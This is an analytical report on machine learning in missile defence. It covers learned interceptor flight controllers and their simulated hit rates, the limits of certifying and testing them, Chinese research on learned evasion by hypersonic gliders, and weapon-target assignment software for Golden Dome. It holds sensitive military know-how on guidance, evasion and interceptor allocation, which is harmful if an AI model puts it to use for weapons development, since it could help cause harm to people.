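Each simulated flight has slightly different aerodynamics. The network doesn't receive these differences as inputs, but it can infer them from how the interceptor responds to commands. If the fins have just moved by 5 degrees and the interceptor has turned less than usual, the fins are probably less effective than modelled, and the network should move them further next time. This requires a memory of recent commands and their effects, so one layer of the network passes a set of internal values from each step to the next. These values change throughout the flight, while the weights learned in training stay fixed.

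Memory also helps with persistent errors. If the interceptor keeps turning slightly less than commanded, a good controller adds up the shortfall over time and gradually moves the fins further. Engineers build this into a conventional autopilot as an integrator, but a learned controller has to develop it during training. When Gaudet replaced the memory layer with an ordinary one, the interceptor hit only 6% of the time, even in ideal conditions, and exceeded the load limit in 34% of flights.

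That is a very poor score, since the standard autopilot never missed in the same conditions. It shows that this network failed to learn to fly without a memory, but other designs can supply past observations in a different way. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a network that learned to intercept targets by steering a drone, using current observations and those from half a second and one second earlier.

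### Results in simulation

As in the jerk-estimation study, Gaudet ran 5,000 simulated engagements for each case and counted a miss of up to 25 centimetres as a hit. In the basic case with an evading target, the radome bends the waves by up to about 0.5 milliradians, and the aerodynamic forces can differ from the model by up to 10%. The target makes a single step change in acceleration, weaves smoothly or jinks abruptly, each about a third of the time.

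| Conditions | Standard autopilot | Learned gains | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (no evasion, no radome or aerodynamic error) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic case with evading target | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Radome error twice as large | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Radome error four times as large | 35% | 45% | 69% |
| Radome error ten times as large | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| Aerodynamic error up to 40% | 60% | 70% | 84% |
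| Target able to turn twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |
| Step changes only | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Weaving only | 47% | 65% | 95% |
| Jinking only | 66% | 75% | 90% |

The standard autopilot's 70% hit rate is an average of very different results. The autopilot almost never misses a target that makes one step change, but it misses a weaving target more than half the time. Attackers have good reason to make their missiles weave, because a weaving missile can dodge without straying far from the route to its own target.

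The hit rate also depends on how often the weave repeats. When it repeats every tenth of a second, all three controllers hit 100% of the time. At 4 g, such a target moves only about 1 centimetre to either side, so the interceptor does not need to follow the weave. When the weave repeats every half second, the target moves about 25 centimetres each way, and the hit rates fall to 50% for the standard autopilot, 45% with learned gains and 63% for the fully learned controller. At one second, the movement grows to about a metre. The standard autopilot then hits only 24% of the time, while the fully learned controller's hit rate rises to 88%, probably because it responds fast enough to follow the slower weave.

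Gaudet also tested the controllers against manoeuvres that were not in their training data, from a wider range of starting conditions. Against a weave with a changing rhythm, the fully learned controller hit 92% of the time and the standard autopilot 58%. Against regular full reversals, the rates fell to 70% and 42%. The fully learned controller therefore seems to have learned more than how to counter a few specific manoeuvres, at least within the same simulator.

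The learned-gain version is less consistent. It does better than the standard autopilot in the basic case, but four or five percentage points worse against the half-second weave and the weave with a changing rhythm, where it scored 54%. With 5,000 flights per case, chance typically shifts a rate near 50% by only about 0.7 points, so it is unlikely to explain these deficits.

The comparison is fairly generous to the standard autopilot. Gaudet assumed that it controlled roll perfectly, and retuned it in the same simulator because the textbook settings worked poorly above 15 km. However, Gaudet trained the fully learned controller with aerodynamic errors of 10%, then 20%, then 40%, and the learned-gain version only with errors of up to 10%. This could explain some of the difference between 80% and 95%.

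### How many interceptors is the improvement worth?

Gaudet concludes that a defender would need 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot to match one with the fully learned controller. If each interceptor misses with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, then *n* interceptors all miss with probability *p*ⁿ. The standard autopilot misses 30% of the time and the learned controller 5%, so:

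0.30ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = log 0.05/log 0.30 = 2.5

Two standard interceptors would hit at least once 91% of the time, and three would do so 97% of the time.

As with the filters, interceptors that face the same manoeuvre are unlikely to miss independently. The standard autopilot misses 2% of the time against a step change, 53% against a weave and 34% against a jink. If the target picks one of the three at random, two standard interceptors both miss about 13% of the time, but the simple formula gives 9%. About 3.3 standard interceptors are then needed to match one learned interceptor, so the figure of 2.5 may understate the advantage of a single learned interceptor. A second learned interceptor would also add less protection than the formula suggests.

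The ratio also applies only to interceptors fired together. A defender with time to check the result of each shot before firing again would use an average of 1.43 interceptors per missile destroyed with the standard autopilot and 1.05 with the learned one, a ratio of only 1.4.

The ratio can also be high when both kinds of interceptor perform poorly. With ten times the radome error, one learned interceptor is worth 2.7 standard ones, slightly more than in the basic case. But it hits only 27% of the time, so a defender would need nine or ten of them for a 95% chance of stopping one missile, and would gain more from a better radome than from a better controller.

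If the 95% success rate held in practice, it could give a commander more time. In the worked example, a defender who plans for a second attempt must launch the first interceptor about a minute earlier than one who relies on a single shot. One interceptor with learned guidance would succeed more often than two standard ones fired in succession, so the commander could rely on a single shot and use the extra minute to check the track or wait for the target to become clear. A defender with plenty of interceptors could gain the same minute by firing two standard ones together.

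### What the 95% leaves out

The most important simplification in Gaudet's simulation is that the guidance law receives the true relative velocity, which a real interceptor has to estimate. The simulated seeker measures the target's position with some error, but the guidance law uses the true velocity to calculate both the closing speed and the line-of-sight rate. At a distance of 12 km, a sideways velocity error of 10 metres per second makes the line of sight seem to rotate at 0.8 milliradians per second, which produces a false command of about 2 g.

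Having to estimate the velocity would probably lower the hit rate. In the jerk-estimation study by Gaudet and colleagues, it fell from 91% to 62% even with the learned filter. Neither study reports how the standard autopilot performs with an estimated velocity, so the learned controller's lead in that situation is unknown. At 62%, few commanders would want to rely on a single shot, so most of the extra minute would be lost.

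The simulated interceptor is also unusually small, at 1.05 metres long and 13.5 kg, and its shape comes from an Army Research Laboratory study of a long-range projectile. Patriot's PAC-3 is about five metres long and weighs more than 300 kg. A small body can rotate faster than a large one, so the hit rates should not be applied to any existing weapon, although the same training method could work for a larger interceptor.

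The tested altitudes also limit the result. The simulated interceptor steers only with fins, and the engagements end between about 13 and 32 km. That covers the lower part of a glide vehicle's usual altitude range and its final dive, but not a glide at 40 or 50 km, where an interceptor needs thrusters and a network would have to learn to control them separately.

The target's manoeuvres are random, too, whereas an attacker could train a missile to exploit the controller's weaknesses. A simulator can also contain mistakes that nobody notices until the first flight.

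### A learned controller in the air

van Hamersveld and colleagues did take their controller out of the simulator. They built a small propeller-driven interceptor for use against drones, with a fixed camera in the nose and a maximum speed of about 40 metres per second. Its network replaces both the guidance law and the autopilot. The inputs include a filtered estimate of the target's position and velocity, and the outputs control the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder.

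In simulation, the researchers compared the network with proportional navigation and with pure pursuit, which keeps the interceptor's nose pointed at the target. Passing within 3 metres counted as an interception. Against targets that accelerated hard, the network succeeded 78% of the time, pure pursuit 62% and proportional navigation 54%. However, pure pursuit did better against a fast target that flew straight, succeeding 92% of the time compared with the network's 70%. Some of that target's speeds were outside the range the network was trained on.

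Proportional navigation was at a disadvantage in this test. Missiles that use it usually have a seeker that can swivel to follow the target, but the drone's camera was fixed and had a 60-degree field of view, so turning onto a collision course could make the drone lose sight of the target. The researchers also found the closing speed too noisy to use, so they substituted the interceptor's own speed in the guidance law. They tuned the conventional autopilot's 16 gains by hand. But these handicaps don't explain the whole difference, because the network also did better when all three controllers had a simulated camera with perfect detection and a 180-degree view.

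In real flight, the network first chased imaginary targets that a computer projected into its camera image. It passed through a stationary target in five of six attempts and came within 3 metres of a moving target in four of eight. It then flew against a real drone whose pilot tried to evade it. The researchers count three of these six attempts as successful.

The standard for success was looser in those last flights, because the pilots took over to prevent a collision. In the three successful attempts, camera images showed the interceptor 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres from its target. It may have come closer afterwards, but the target's flight log was corrupted, so nobody can check. With only six attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The flights show that the network works outside the simulator, but not that it works better than the conventional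 controllers, which the researchers did not fly.

The transfer to real flight is still impressive, partly because the researchers found after the flights that an error in their training software had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The network worked despite this error, probably because they had also varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30% during training. It was less tolerant of other differences. An early version, which also received the time since the start of the engagement, behaved unpredictably when that time exceeded any value in its training. Earlier test flights had also supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second to a network trained on data supplied 40 to 50 times a second.

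A hypersonic interceptor would have far less room for such errors. It has to pass within 25 centimetres of its target while closing at about 6 km/s, whereas the drone needs to come within 3 metres at tens of metres per second. Each test also destroys an expensive missile, so engineers can't run dozens to find out which details matter.

### Accuracy against ease of certification

Before an armed force accepts an interceptor, engineers have to show that its flight controller is stable, meaning that disturbances die away instead of growing until the missile tumbles or breaks up. For a conventional autopilot, they approximate the aerodynamics at each flight condition with linear equations. They can then calculate the gain margin, which is how much more strongly the interceptor could respond to its fins than the model predicts before it becomes unstable. This calculation does not work for a neural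 network that moves the fins directly, because the network's response is not linear.

Gaudet suggests that the learned-gain version could go through much the same certification as current autopilots. Engineers would limit how far the network can change each gain, so that every permitted setting leaves an adequate margin. The idea is sensible, but the version that produced the hit rates above did not have its limits set this way. The network's adjustments reached their existing limits at times, so tighter limits could reduce its 80% hit rate.

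An autopilot can pass the linear calculation and still be unstable at some point in flight because, as Gaudet points out, real hypersonic aerodynamics are not linear and can differ considerably from the model. A very large margin would protect against this but reduce accuracy. Engineers therefore need thousands of simulated flights for either kind of controller, followed by flight tests. In the simulations with aerodynamic errors of up to 40%, the standard autopilot exceeded the load limit in 3.4% of flights, the learned-gain version in 3.2% and the fully learned controller in 0.8%.

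If 5,000 simulated flights produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.06%, but only in the conditions they simulated. Engineers can trace an unexpected movement by a conventional autopilot to a particular gain or measurement, but van Hamersveld and colleagues never found out why the drone's network kept swinging its rudder from side to side, both in simulation and in the air. They tested whether the movement helped to judge distance, recover a lost target or slow the aircraft down, and the results supported none of these explanations. An examiner would have good reason to withhold approval from an armed interceptor that behaved the same way.

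The learned-gain version would probably be easier to approve, but it has little or no advantage against some of the manoeuvres an attacker is most likely to choose. The fully learned controller is the better candidate for flight tests because its advantage is larger and much more consistent. A failure would also have limited consequences, because neither controller selects the target. If the network fails, the interceptor misses or breaks up, which leaves the defender in much the same position as any other miss.

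Engineers may be able to combine learned and conventional control in one interceptor. When van Hamersveld and colleagues used a conventional damper to control the rudder and left the rest to the network, the interception rate in simulation did not fall significantly.

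## Can simulated results be trusted against an opponent who adapts?

Simulated results are a reasonable guide to which of two designs copes better with a stated set of targets, but a poor guide to how often either would hit a real hypersonic missile, because an attacker may choose missiles that look and fly differently from the targets researchers simulated. Broader training, safeguards and flight tests can narrow the gap between simulated and real performance, but the United States flies very few hypersonic targets for such tests.

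### Why real data are scarce

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews missile defence testing every year. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers October 2024 to September 2025, reports that the Missile Defense Agency took part in four hypersonic flight events. The agency collected data at two joint Army and Navy events, in December and April, and from its own test glider in January. The fourth event was the March flight in which the USS Pinckney simulated a shot. None of the four involved firing a real interceptor.

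DOT&E gives no cost per flight, and DefenseScoop noted that the Missile Defense Agency's budget request does not detail spending on Project Maverick. In that test, planned for fiscal 2027, elevated sensors, probably on aircraft and satellites, will track a glide vehicle as it flies up the US East Coast, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027*.

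The price of the US Navy's offensive hypersonic missile gives a rough idea of what live tests would cost. *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the planned cost at nearly $50 million per missile. At that price, flying the 5,000 engagements simulated in each of Gaudet's test cases would cost about $250 billion, though targets could well be cheaper. The Missile Defense Agency is looking for more targets at much lower cost, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Seeks ‘Paradigm Shift’ With New Missile Defense Targets Program*. DOT&E also counts range safety, security and logistics among the limits on live testing.

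More test flights would still use American vehicles. Russia and China keep their designs secret, so engineers have to build targets and computer models of enemy missiles partly from intelligence. DOT&E runs a joint unit with the Defense Intelligence Agency that supplies data for judging whether these targets and models are good enough. The target in the March 2025 test was a medium-range ballistic missile with a hypersonic front end, designed for testing against "a variety of hypersonic threats", according to the Missile Defense Agency. A target meant to represent several missiles probably matches none of them exactly. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that opponents develop new missiles faster than the United States develops targets and models.

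Wars supply measurements of real enemy missiles. During fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems had performed in real events, and DOT&E calls this work highly valuable for improving software. But most of those missiles were ballistic, and the data do not always reach the people who could use them. For example, DOT&E has no access to the US Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

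### A simulation with the answer built in

Researchers who lack measurements sometimes use assumptions instead, and the output can then look like evidence. In *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (*Journal of Defence Studies*), Rahman (2025) compared "AI-integrated" missile defence with traditional systems and concluded that AI brings faster detection, fewer false alarms and more interceptions. The statistics look overwhelming. For interceptions, Rahman reports a probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁷⁶ that chance alone would produce such a large difference.

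No real missile, sensor or trained network contributed to that number. Rahman assumed that the AI system intercepts 85% of missiles and the traditional one 60%, and then ran a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter in the data:

*t* = difference/(*s*√(2/*n*))

Here *s* is the typical scatter within each group and *n* is the number of values in each. The reported results fit *n* = 100, and the values are presumably random numbers scattered around the assumed rates. With a difference of 0.25, Rahman's *t* of 30 implies a scatter of about 0.06. If Rahman had generated 10,000 values for each system, *t* would have been about 300 and the probability far smaller, but the result would have provided no more evidence about missile defence.

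One result contradicts the inputs. Rahman assumed that the AI system would raise more false alarms (50% compared with 15%) because it would be more sensitive, but the t-test showed it raising far fewer. The article's summary table gives the rates as 20% and 10%, apparently because Rahman swapped two rows, but the AI system is worse there too. Either the test used different numbers from those in the article, or Rahman reversed the sign.

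The article also simulates a mass attack of 100 missiles. For each missile, the program drew a random number between 0 and 1 and counted an interception if the number was below 0.8 for the AI system or below 0.5 for the traditional one. The AI system stopped 70 missiles and the traditional one 55. Over many runs, these settings would average 80 and 50 interceptions, so the single run understated the advantage Rahman had built into the simulation.

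Rahman states the assumptions openly but presents them as findings in the conclusion. A calculation like this could estimate how many missiles would get through if AI raised the interception rate to 80%, but it is not evidence that AI would raise it. Gaudet's simulations are much better evidence, because their hit rate results from the simulated flights, in which the learned controller could have missed.

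### Targets outside the training data

Even a simulation run in good faith can give misleading results if real targets differ from the simulated ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is used and those in its training data.

A simple example shows how engineers can miss a model's errors outside the range of its training data. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed. Suppose a model does not include that law and instead fits a straight line to the squares of speeds between 2 and 3 km/s. The line 5*v* − 6.125 is accurate to within about 3% in that range. At 5 km/s it gives 18.9 instead of 25, about a quarter too low, and at 1.5 km/s it is 39% too low. More test data from between 2 and 3 km/s would not reveal these errors. A neural network can fit a far more complicated curve, but its training data provide just as little information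 about what happens outside their range.

In most uses of machine learning, such shifts happen by accident. An attacker has a reason to cause them. The average hit rate in a study is

*H* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

where each *p* is the share of targets that fly a particular manoeuvre and each *h* is the hit rate against it. The researchers choose the shares. An attacker who learns which manoeuvre has the lowest hit rate can use it every time, and *H* then falls to that lowest rate. Gaudet's learned flight controller, for example, hit 95% of the time in its basic case but 70% against regular full reversals. There may also be worse manoeuvres that nobody tested. The attacker needs some knowledge of the defence to find them, but a long war provides plenty of chances to learn, as the changed flight paths of Russian missiles over Ukraine suggest.

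Attackers can also change what the sensors measure, with decoys that resemble the missile or a missile whose heat or radar signature differs from the expected one. Suppose the software labels a real missile correctly 95% of the time and mistakes a decoy for a missile 5% of the time. If one missile arrives with six decoys, the chance that an object labelled "missile" is the real one is

0.95/(0.95 + 6 × 0.05) = 76%

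If a new kind of decoy fools the software half the time, the chance drops to 24%. The software would still score 95% on the old test data, so the defender might not discover the problem until an attack.

### Chinese research on learned evasion

Some researchers have applied reinforcement learning to the attacker's side. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026) reviews Chinese work on this for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre at the US Air Force's Air University. It centres on a 2022 paper by Jiang, Nan, Zhang and Li at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

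The Nanjing researchers proposed a network that would calculate during flight how a glide vehicle should respond to several interceptors. Gliders currently fly manoeuvres largely programmed before launch, according to Osborn. Because reinforcement learning generates its own training data, the researchers could train the network without records of real engagements. Osborn reports no success rate or flight test, and notes that the paper does not specify which defensive systems would launch the interceptors.

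Such a network plausibly works in simulation, as the 2025 study of an aircraft evading a missile suggests, but that doesn't show that China has put one into its DF-17 or longer-range DF-27. Osborn's main evidence is a September 2025 article in the state-run newspaper Global Times that credited the DF-17 with "stronger defense penetrating capability". Osborn suggests that this could refer to the kind of guidance in the Nanjing paper, but warns that the newspaper may be exaggerating and that the similarity is not confirmation.

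The link is probably even weaker than that. The phrase comes from a passage that introduces the DF-17 by describing its debut at a 2019 parade, three years before the Nanjing paper. It could just mean that a glide vehicle is harder to intercept than an ordinary ballistic missile. There is good public evidence that Chinese researchers have studied learned evasion, but none that a Chinese missile in service uses it.

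Osborn also doubts that the network would be reliable, because an AI system is typically only as good as its database. That describes reinforcement learning poorly, but the doubt is sound, because Chinese researchers do not know exactly how American interceptors behave, and the Glide Phase Interceptor is still in development. If the simulated interceptor behaved differently from the real one, a glider could waste speed and range on useless turns. Osborn suggests that a defender might also mislead the network deliberately. The attacker still has the easier problem, since a glider can fall back on a manoeuvre programmed before launch, while the defender has to respond to whatever arrives.

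### Broader training and safeguards

One way to make simulated results more trustworthy is to vary the simulated conditions so widely that real ones are likely to fall within the range, as van Hamersveld and colleagues did for their drone. DOT&E similarly wants tests to use "parametric" targets, whose properties engineers can change to explore many possible threats quickly.

Ten properties of the enemy with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, and a fast simulator can run them all. If a design performs well in every one, its success does not depend on one lucky guess about the enemy, but it could still fail because of an eleventh property that nobody thought to vary.

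Defenders could also train a simulated attacker to search for the interceptor's weaknesses, then retrain the interceptor against whatever the attacker finds. The search might reveal failures that no engineer would have imagined. It might also exploit errors in the simulator, producing failures that would not occur in real flight. Even if the search finds nothing, the interceptor may still have weaknesses.

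A missile's physical limits provide a firmer guarantee, at least for a short time. If a missile cannot turn harder than 4 g, it cannot be more than about 2 km from its straight path after 10 seconds, whatever software controls it. An interceptor that can reach every point within those 2 km does not need to forecast the turn. The defender's software can also reject any forecast that requires an impossible manoeuvre. After a minute, however, the limit is 71 km, which is too wide to help much. The 4 g figure would also be an estimate, because the missile's design is secret.

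Physical limits help less against deception. Inside the atmosphere, a light decoy slows down faster than a heavy missile of the same size and shape, which helps defenders tell them apart, but above the atmosphere the two travel together.

Engineers can also keep a conventional filter as a fallback in case a network fails. The filter calculates how far a measurement should typically fall from the prediction. In the earlier example, a prediction error of 300 metres and a measurement error of 100 metres combine to give:

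√(300² + 100²) = 316 metres

A gap of 1 km is 3.2 times as large, and chance alone would produce one that big only about once in 600 measurements. If a track that relies on a network keeps producing such gaps, the software can switch the network off. Engineers can read and test this rule easily. But the fallback can only be as good as the conventional filter, and in the jerk-estimation study, interceptors using a conventional filter usually missed weaving targets. In the last few seconds there may be too few measurements to justify a switch. A smoothly moving decoy would not trigger a switch, because the measurements would match the predictions.

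### What ground and flight tests add

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real equipment, such as a radar's processor or an interceptor's computer, to a simulator that supplies artificial signals. This can expose timing and communication faults that a simulation on one computer would miss. According to DOT&E, a rehearsal for a ground test campaign in fiscal 2025 revealed many integration problems before formal testing began. But the simulated missile in these tests still comes from a model of the threat, and if that model is wrong, equipment that passes the test can still fail in combat.

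DOT&E therefore wants independent experts to accredit the models, which means confirming that each is good enough for its intended use. The Missile Defense Agency has sped up accreditation, but there is still no accredited model of Patriot for these tests, and nobody has validated the models of debris from interceptions. In fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole missile defence system. DOT&E considers such a simulation essential to fully assess how effective the system is.

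Flights against real targets provide the best check on the simulator. DOT&E recommends carrying out relevant intercept flights before the formal simulation runs, so that engineers can compare their models with real data, particularly on debris. But in September 2025 the agency delivered results from formal simulations of Aegis against selected ballistic and hypersonic threats when a live SM-6 shot at a hypersonic target was still only planned. DOT&E nevertheless describes Aegis as having "demonstrated" a capability to engage some hypersonic missiles in the last phase of flight. The description is generous, because the result is based on simulations and a flight with a simulated shot.

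A few live interceptions would not establish a hit rate, either. An interceptor that hits only 47% of the time would still hit four targets out of four about once in 20 attempts. The standard autopilot hit 70% of the time in Gaudet's basic case. To show with 95% confidence that an interceptor does better than that, testers would need nine hits in a row, and even an interceptor that hits 95% of the time would manage that only 63% of the time. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 hits without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At $50 million each, the 59 targets would cost about $3 billion, plus the cost of the interceptors.

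Flight tests are much more useful for checking a simulator than for estimating how often an interceptor hits, because each flight gives only one hit or miss but thousands of measurements. Engineers can use the simulator to predict the interceptor's turns and sensor readings, then compare the predictions with the flight recordings. This works best when the target does something the software's designers did not prepare for. DOT&E has complained since fiscal 2022 that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability instead of making them operationally realistic. A separate team could choose the target's manoeuvres and decoys and keep them secret from the crew and the software's designers until after the flight.

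## How does software decide which interceptor takes which missile?

When several missiles arrive at once, software estimates the total damage expected under different ways of assigning interceptors to missiles, then recommends the assignment with the least. This calculation doesn't need machine learning, and its most important inputs are human judgements. The US Air Force has found that AI tools can greatly speed up a related kind of planning, but its experiments are weak evidence about missile defence.

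### The assignment problem

Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) traces it back to work by Manne in 1958. The aim is to find the plan that minimises:

expected damage = *V*₁*M*₁ + *V*₂*M*₂ + *V*₃*M*₃ + …

The sum has one term for each incoming missile. *V* is the damage the missile would do if it got through, and *M* is the chance that every interceptor sent at it misses. For two interceptors with hit chances *p* and *q*, *M* is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if their misses are independent. If the defender sends none, *M* is 1.

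Suppose a defender has four interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and faces three missiles that would do 10, 5 and 1 units of damage. A missile has a 0.3 chance of getting through if the defender fires one interceptor at it, and a 0.09 chance if the defender fires two. If the defender fires two at the most dangerous missile and one at each of the others, the expected damage is 10 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.7 units.

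| Interceptors sent at missiles worth 10, 5 and 1 | Expected damage | Average number of missiles getting through | Chance of stopping all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.7 | 0.69 | 45% |
| 2, 2, 0 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.77 | 1.33 | 0% |
| 4, 0, 0 | 6.08 | 2.01 | 0% |

The best plan assigns no interceptors to the third missile. It lets more missiles through on average than covering all three, but they do less damage. A commander who cared most about stopping every missile would choose a different plan, so somebody has to decide both what each target is worth and what the software should minimise.

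Small changes in those values can change the plan. If the third missile were worth 1.6 instead of 1, it would be better to cover it. The mathematics can't determine whether a power station is worth 1 or 1.6 if an airbase is worth 10. People have to decide that before the attack, because the three minutes in the worked example are too short for a debate.

The best plan also depends on the hit chance. Above 0.8, the defender in this example should cover all three missiles, so software that assumed 0.9 when the true figure was 0.7 would choose the worse plan. Misses with a shared cause can also change the best plan. If a second interceptor had less than a 47% chance of hitting a missile that the first had missed, the defender would do better to send it at the third missile than at the missile worth 5.

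Hypersonic missiles make the values uncertain because the defender may not know where a missile is going. If a glider has a 30% chance of heading for a target worth 10 and a 70% chance of heading for one worth 1, its expected value is 3.7. That figure changes each time the glider turns, so the software has to compare the plans again.

### Holding interceptors back

A defender with time for two rounds of firing can cut the expected damage from 2.35 to about 1.24 with the same four interceptors. The best opening is to fire one at each of the two most dangerous missiles and keep two back. If both hit, the defender can fire the remaining two at the third missile. If one misses, the defender fires both at the missile that was missed.

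This is known as shoot-look-shoot, and *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* examines it for several objectives, including some with a deadline. The saving depends on the sensors correctly showing which missiles survived. The method also takes time, about a minute in the worked example. Planning software that saves a minute could therefore nearly halve the damage without better interceptors.

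### Exact answers and shortcuts

With 20 interceptors and 10 missiles, each interceptor has 10 possible targets, which makes 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

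The problem is hard because the interceptors differ. If all 20 were interchangeable, there would be only about 10 million distinct plans, and a simple rule would find the best one without checking them. The rule assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the missile where it most reduces expected damage. In the example above, the successive reductions are 7, 3.5, 2.1 and 1.05, and the rule produces the best plan, which assigns two interceptors to each of the first two missiles.

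The same rule can fail badly when interceptors differ. Suppose two missiles would each do 10 units of damage if they got through. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of hitting the northern missile and a 0.8 chance of hitting the southern one. Interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against the northern missile but only a 0.1 chance against the southern one, which it can barely reach. The rule first sends A north, because that gives the largest single reduction in expected damage, and then sends B south. The expected damage is then 10 units, whereas swapping the two interceptors would reduce it to 4.

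A program can fix this mistake by trying swaps after it has a first plan. Such shortcuts, called heuristics, usually give a good plan quickly but don't guarantee the best one. Exact methods can be much faster than the number of possible plans suggests, because they rule out large groups of plans without examining each one. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) cites an exact method that, according to its paper's title, solves large problems "in seconds". In a real attack, many interceptors would also be unable to reach many of the missiles, so the program could exclude those pairings from the start.

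*Distributed Marginal Return* describes how researchers have extended the basic assignment problem to cover limits on the number of weapons per target, hit probabilities that fall over time, and several rounds in which the values change. One extension models the placement of air defence batteries as a game against an attacker who responds to it.

### What learning could add

A trained network could help with these harder versions. It does most of its calculation during training, so in an attack it can propose a plan in milliseconds. Reinforcement learning also suits decisions with delayed consequences, such as keeping interceptors for a second wave, because the reward can depend on the total damage from the attack. As with guidance, though, a real attack could differ from the simulated ones used in training.

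*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to update interceptor assignments during an engagement. It notes that classical methods usually assign interceptors before calculating their flight paths, which simplifies the problem but can miss better plans. This is a weakness against a manoeuvring missile, since an interceptor's chance of hitting depends on how far it has to turn. But a language model is an odd choice for the calculation itself, because an ordinary program can compare numerical plans faster and more reliably.

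Assignment suits machine learning better than guidance in one respect, because software can use the formula to score any proposed plan almost instantly. A battery could run a network and a heuristic side by side and use whichever plan had the lower expected damage, so a poor suggestion from the network would do little harm. But the comparison would not reveal a wrong damage value or hit chance, because the software would score both plans with the same inputs.

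### Golden Dome's battle management

Golden Dome would have to assign targets to interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* reports that Guetlein's top priority for 2026 was the command-and-control software, which he described as a "glue layer" on top of existing tactical systems. Systems such as Aegis would presumably still calculate their own launches, while the new layer would share tracking data and divide the targets between them.

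AFCEA reported that a consortium of nine companies is developing the software and that Guetlein wanted it ready by summer 2026. Press reports in March named Anduril, Palantir, Aalyria, Scale AI and Swoop as contributors, according to *Anduril, Palantir Join Golden Dome Software Effort* (Thomas, 2026). Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman are involved in the broader effort.

The programme's first two large tests focused on this software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Guetlein found the tests very promising but shared few details, and that the Pentagon has not disclosed its proposed design. Outsiders therefore can't tell how, or how well, the software assigns interceptors. The programme plans larger tests over the next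 year if it has the money. In August, Guetlein warned that work could stop in October unless Congress continued the funding (Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026)).

Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control, at least in general terms. Lisa Porter, the former Pentagon official who called hypersonic defence a "colossally hard problem", goes further and argues that battle management must be fully autonomous, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025). A contractor told Defense One that AI could cut the number of people needed for fire control from a dozen to two.

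Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that defends North American airspace, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación. Assignment doesn't need to be that fast. In the earlier calculation for interceptors in orbit, giving permission beforehand reduced the number needed to about 320. Taking one second to assign them would raise that number by about 1%, while taking 30 seconds would raise it by more than half. An ordinary optimisation program could plausibly assign interceptors within a second, so the demand for speed alone doesn't justify using machine learning.

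### Who writes the rules?

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the government has bought the sensors and is buying the interceptors, but has not yet bought "the decision". They searched the contract awards for a rule connecting sensors to interceptors, a model for rehearsing it or a test to prove it, and found none. They support Golden Dome and accept that a large attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot, but they worry that nobody has specified what the software should do instead.

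They give three examples of failures after detection. In December 2023, drones flew over an American airbase in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, but nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22 in Jordan at the same time as a returning friendly drone. The defenders fired no interceptor, and the attack drone killed three American soldiers. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets.

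The Red Sea example is the closest to the assignment problem. The formula as written includes no penalty for using an interceptor the defender already owns, so the software recommends firing at anything that could do damage. To save interceptors for later, someone has to add a penalty for each shot. With a penalty of 2 units of damage in the four-interceptor example, the software would fire only three, because the fourth reduces the expected damage by 1.05.

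Gopalaswamy and Dant overstate the case when they write that the decision has not been bought, since nine companies are working on the command-and-control software and the first tests have been run. The rules may also exist in secret. But software that can carry any plan from a sensor to an interceptor still needs the damage values, the cost of a shot and the conditions for automatic fire, and the government has published none of these. The article also recommends giving the integration work to independent contractors, some of which are already waiting for it, so Gopalaswamy and Dant are not writing as purely academic observers.

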